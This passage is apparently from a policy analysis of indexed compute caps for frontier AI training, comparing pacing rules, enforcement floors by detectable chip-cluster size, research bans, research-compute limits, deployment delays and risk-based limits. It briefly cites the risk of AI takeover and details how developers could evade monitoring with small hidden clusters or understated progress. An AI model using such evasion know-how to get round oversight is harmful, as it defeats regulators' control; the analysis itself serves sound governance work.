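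Legislators may never agree on a value for k, but they might agree on how much they would give up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that minimizes the risk of catastrophe subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. A legislature could similarly choose the longest delay it would accept and set the tightest cap that stays within that limit.

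### Four rules in two futures

The regulator also has to decide how the cap will respond to new evidence. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, which applies the same restriction throughout, from conditional pacing, which depends on a risk assessment or a capability threshold. These four rules range from one to the other:

- **Adjustment by estimate.** Every six months the regulator measures the total efficiency gain, using evidence that is three months old. From that point it lowers the cap at the latest measured rate.
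- **Fixed decline.** The cap falls 10× a year, whatever the evidence shows.
- **Suspendable decline.** The cap falls 50× a year. If a six-monthly review finds that it is too tight, the regulator holds it steady until the next review.
- **Adjustment after an alarm.** The cap stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until a detector reports that progress has accelerated. The regulator then lowers it to the correct level and waits for the next alarm.

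In the steady future, efficiency grows 10× a year for two years, so the correct cap at the end is 10²³ FLOP. In the accelerating future, it grows 10× in the first year and 100× in the second, so the correct cap is 10²² FLOP. The example assumes that every measurement is exact and that the detector takes five months to register the acceleration. The table shows the caps just before the review at the end of the second year.

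| Rule | Steady: final cap | Steady: largest error | Accelerating: final cap | Accelerating: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment by estimate | 10²³ FLOP | None | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 3.2× too loose |
| Fixed decline | 10²³ | None | 10²³ | 10× too loose |
| Suspendable decline | 2 × 10²³ | 2.2× too tight | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.8× too loose |
| Adjustment after an alarm | 10²⁵ | 100× too loose | 1.5 × 10²³ | 68× too loose |

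Adjustment by estimate does well here partly because the measurements are exact. If the regulator underestimated the gain by a factor of 1.5, the largest error in the accelerating future would rise from 3.2× to about 4.7×.

The fixed decline is perfect in the steady future only because the legislature happened to guess the right rate. If efficiency grew at 2× a year, the cap would be 25 times too tight after two years, and at 50× a year it would be 25 times too loose. The suspendable decline is much less sensitive to a bad guess. At a true rate of 2×, the cap would be five times too tight when the decline was suspended at the first review, and too tight by a factor of less than two by the end of the second year.

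The alarm rule does worst in the steady future because the detector responds only to a change in the rate. Efficiency grows a hundredfold without setting it off, so the regulator would correct the cap only after a false alarm. Real detectors raise many false alarms, but that isn't a good reason to rely on them. An alarm based on the level of capability would work better, such as one that goes off when models trained under the cap improve by three ECI points.

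The rules also behave differently if companies stop supplying data after the first year and nobody can calculate the index. With the suspendable decline, the cap keeps falling, and a year later it is 3.5 times too tight in the steady future and 2.8 times too loose in the accelerating one. With adjustment by estimate, the regulator would probably continue at the last measured rate, which leaves the cap 10 times too loose if progress accelerates. With the alarm rule, the cap stays where it is and ends up 1,000 times too loose.

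This makes the suspendable decline the best of the four for anyone who thinks a loose cap is worse than a tight one. It also gives developers a reason to cooperate, since withholding data no longer keeps the cap high. They could still understate their progress to get the decline suspended, so the regulator should suspend it only based on tests it has supervised. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that a restriction should be easy to tighten or loosen, because nobody can predict exactly when extra time will matter most.

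A faster emergency power could deal with an acceleration that exceeds even the 50× default. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless a council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Thirty days is probably too short, and 90 would be more useful. Leading reasoning models have appeared about 53 days apart on average, so an emergency cut would often expire before the next model could be used to check whether the alarm was justified.

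### How low the cap can go

At some point a lower cap stops being enforceable. By Scher and colleagues' figure, 16 H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would reach 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the cap after one year at the 50× rate, in about 146 days. The table gives the times for other caps and the number of chips a violator would need to reach each cap in 90 days.

| Cap | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
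|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 1,300 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | 650 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 130 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 146 days | 26 |
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 1 or 2 |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 of these chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even a violation of the original 10²⁵ cap could therefore be hard to detect if the developer was willing to wait three months. The 26 chips needed for 2 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $800,000 at 2025 prices, and monitors could easily miss them.

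Their agreement addresses this by requiring anyone with more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips to keep them in a monitored facility. They note that if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, so does the size of the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored. At 10× a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two within a year. They suggest that the limit might have to be cut to eight chips, but at 10× a year that would offset less than four months of algorithmic progress.

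On these figures, if monitors can reliably find clusters of 100 or more H100s, the lowest cap they can enforce against a three-month violation is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap that starts at 10²⁵ reaches that floor after 13 months if it falls 10× a year, eight months at 50×, and nearly four years at 2×. If monitors can find only clusters of 1,000 or more, the floor is 8 × 10²⁴, and the cap reaches it in about six weeks at the median rate. Finding smaller clusters would therefore keep an indexed cap enforceable for longer than improving the index would.

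A falling cap also affects more people, because it applies to ordinary scientific and commercial models much sooner than a fixed one would. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that even with a fixed threshold, the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Scher and colleagues would let officials make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, including some runs above the cap. Officials would then have to check that each exempt model was specialised, which would bring back some of the difficulty of measuring capability.

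Developers could also avoid most of the training by starting from an existing model. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had openly released weights. The draft agreement limits further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, but 16 unmonitored H100s could perform that much in 73 days. An indexed cap on new training runs would do little to prevent this unless the regulator also lowered the limit for modifying existing models.

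### A low fixed cap with limits on research

If the institute's restrictions on algorithm research worked completely, the regulator would no longer need to measure the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues don't rely on a steady rate, because some discoveries arrive suddenly. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the average pace. There may be little warning before such a discovery.

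For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the training facility, after checking that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could test the model during training and pause the run if it found worrying capabilities. Tests of these medium-sized models would also show whether efficiency was still improving despite the ban, so they would serve as a small efficiency index within the agreement.

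This requires recognising new methods instead of measuring efficiency. A new architecture should be visible in the code. An improved dataset is harder to judge, because inspectors may not be able to tell whether a developer chose it using an old method or a better one. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so researchers could test many small innovations at that scale without anyone checking.

The main objection is that banning research is a severe step that gives governments intrusive powers over scientists. A ban might also fail, since a few people with ordinary computers could continue in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that without one, algorithmic progress would make any limit on compute ineffective. They would keep the ban narrow and enforce it through interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and whistleblower protection.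 They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a group in the hundreds may be critical to frontier development.

An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed efficiency growth from 10× a year to 1.5×, a fixed cap would take 20 months to become twice as loose as intended, instead of less than four. The ban wouldn't stop existing models from improving through better use of inference compute, a problem that *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines for the institute's proposal.

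### A limit on the share of compute for research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead limit how much of a company's compute goes to improving its models. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After the limit takes effect, about 19% goes to research and 51% to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

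A regulator can enforce a limit on the share of compute a company uses for research without estimating efficiency or converting between capability and compute. The limit also slows the research that produces efficiency gains, while an indexed cap only offsets them afterwards. But a fixed share allows more research compute as the company's total compute grows. Reducing the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute grows 4× a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's spending, research compute returns to its old level in just over a year. The regulator would then have to lower the share further, and would need a way of deciding how fast.

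It would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that limits on inputs "seem fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little if work outside it can't greatly improve capabilities. Their reply is reasonable for large experiments, which would stand out in audited compute logs, but weaker for small ones, which produced many of the innovations Barnett studied.

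Companies may also be able to reduce risk by moving compute from customers to safety research. In Gan's model, a company that does this, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions. Under the rules Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point. This is only one model, and it limits how much service can be lost, so it doesn't show that limits on research are useless. But it suggests that a regulator should specify what companies do with the compute they are no longer allowed to spend on capabilities.

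### Delays before new models can assist research

A waiting period would slow the feedback in which each model helps to build the next. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

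The regulator would only need to check a date and a fingerprint, which are much easier to verify than an efficiency gain. But the rule applies only to models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so somebody still has to compare capabilities. Auditors would also have to check that restricted models weren't running on hidden chips. As Lifland points out, a company could evade the rule by using its publicly released models, or another company's, for its own AI research.

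One objection is that a delay doesn't limit how capable the next model can be. If methods improve 10× a year, they improve 1.8× during a 90-day wait and 5.6× during the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested. If progress accelerates to 100× a year, those figures become 3.1× and 32×. Supporters would answer that the delay is meant to make such an acceleration less likely and to give testers time. annawang's proposal would let training continue during the wait to avoid a software overhang.

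A deployment delay and a limit on research compute seem to work better together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the compute limit alone to be about as good as the delay alone, or slightly better, but they would combine the two if politics allowed. The compute limit slows research immediately, while the delay has longer-term benefits.

### Limits on capability itself

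A government could also directly limit what it cares about, such as the pace of AI progress or the risk. Leicht describes "speed limits" that allow only so much progress at a time. For example, a regulator might let the best model gain no more than seven ECI points a year, half the recent rate for reasoning models. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting risk, with independent assessors checking that each company stays below, for instance, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That limit is looser than it may sound, because a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year.

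A regulator that limits capability doesn't have to estimate training compute, the efficiency rate or how gains vary with scale. The difficulty is in testing the model instead. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, points out that an agent can use extra compute for one long attempt or several shorter ones, and that stopping too early can cut off the step that would have solved the task. A model could therefore be below the limit with one compute budget for testing and above it with another. The law would have to fix that budget, as it would for the index.

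The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit capability directly, but chose compute because nobody can test a model before it exists. Testing during training partly solves this problem, since the regulator can stop a run before it finishes. But capabilities can improve quickly late in training, and a developer may add further capabilities in post-training. A compute cap would still be useful as an outer limit, even if it were too imprecise to be the main control on capability.

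Another weakness of risk assessments is that they depend on expert judgement. Lifland and colleagues consider them the ideal approach if done well, because companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even when these were less efficient. They admit that this approach is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A FLOP count is much cruder, but officials have less room to interpret it as they like.

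### Preparing a fallback before the index fails

The law should specify in advance when the regulator must stop relying on the index. This could be when two independent teams' estimates of the total gain differ by more than a factor of two, when companies stop supplying usable compute figures, or when the cap reaches the lowest level that monitors can enforce. Without such conditions, officials would be tempted to keep publishing the index after it was no longer much use.

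The quickest fallback is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing one as a stopgap by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, and think the government could do this with little preparation. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, but expects alarmed politicians to shut down laboratories or ban new models if nobody has prepared a better option.

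The regulator could replace the pause with a limit on research compute and a waiting period for new models, while keeping the training cap at its lowest enforceable level. The research limit and the waiting period both depend on reliable logs of what each company's chips are doing, and companies need time to set these up. The law should therefore require the logs from the day the cap takes effect. The regulator also needs them from that day to calculate the index.
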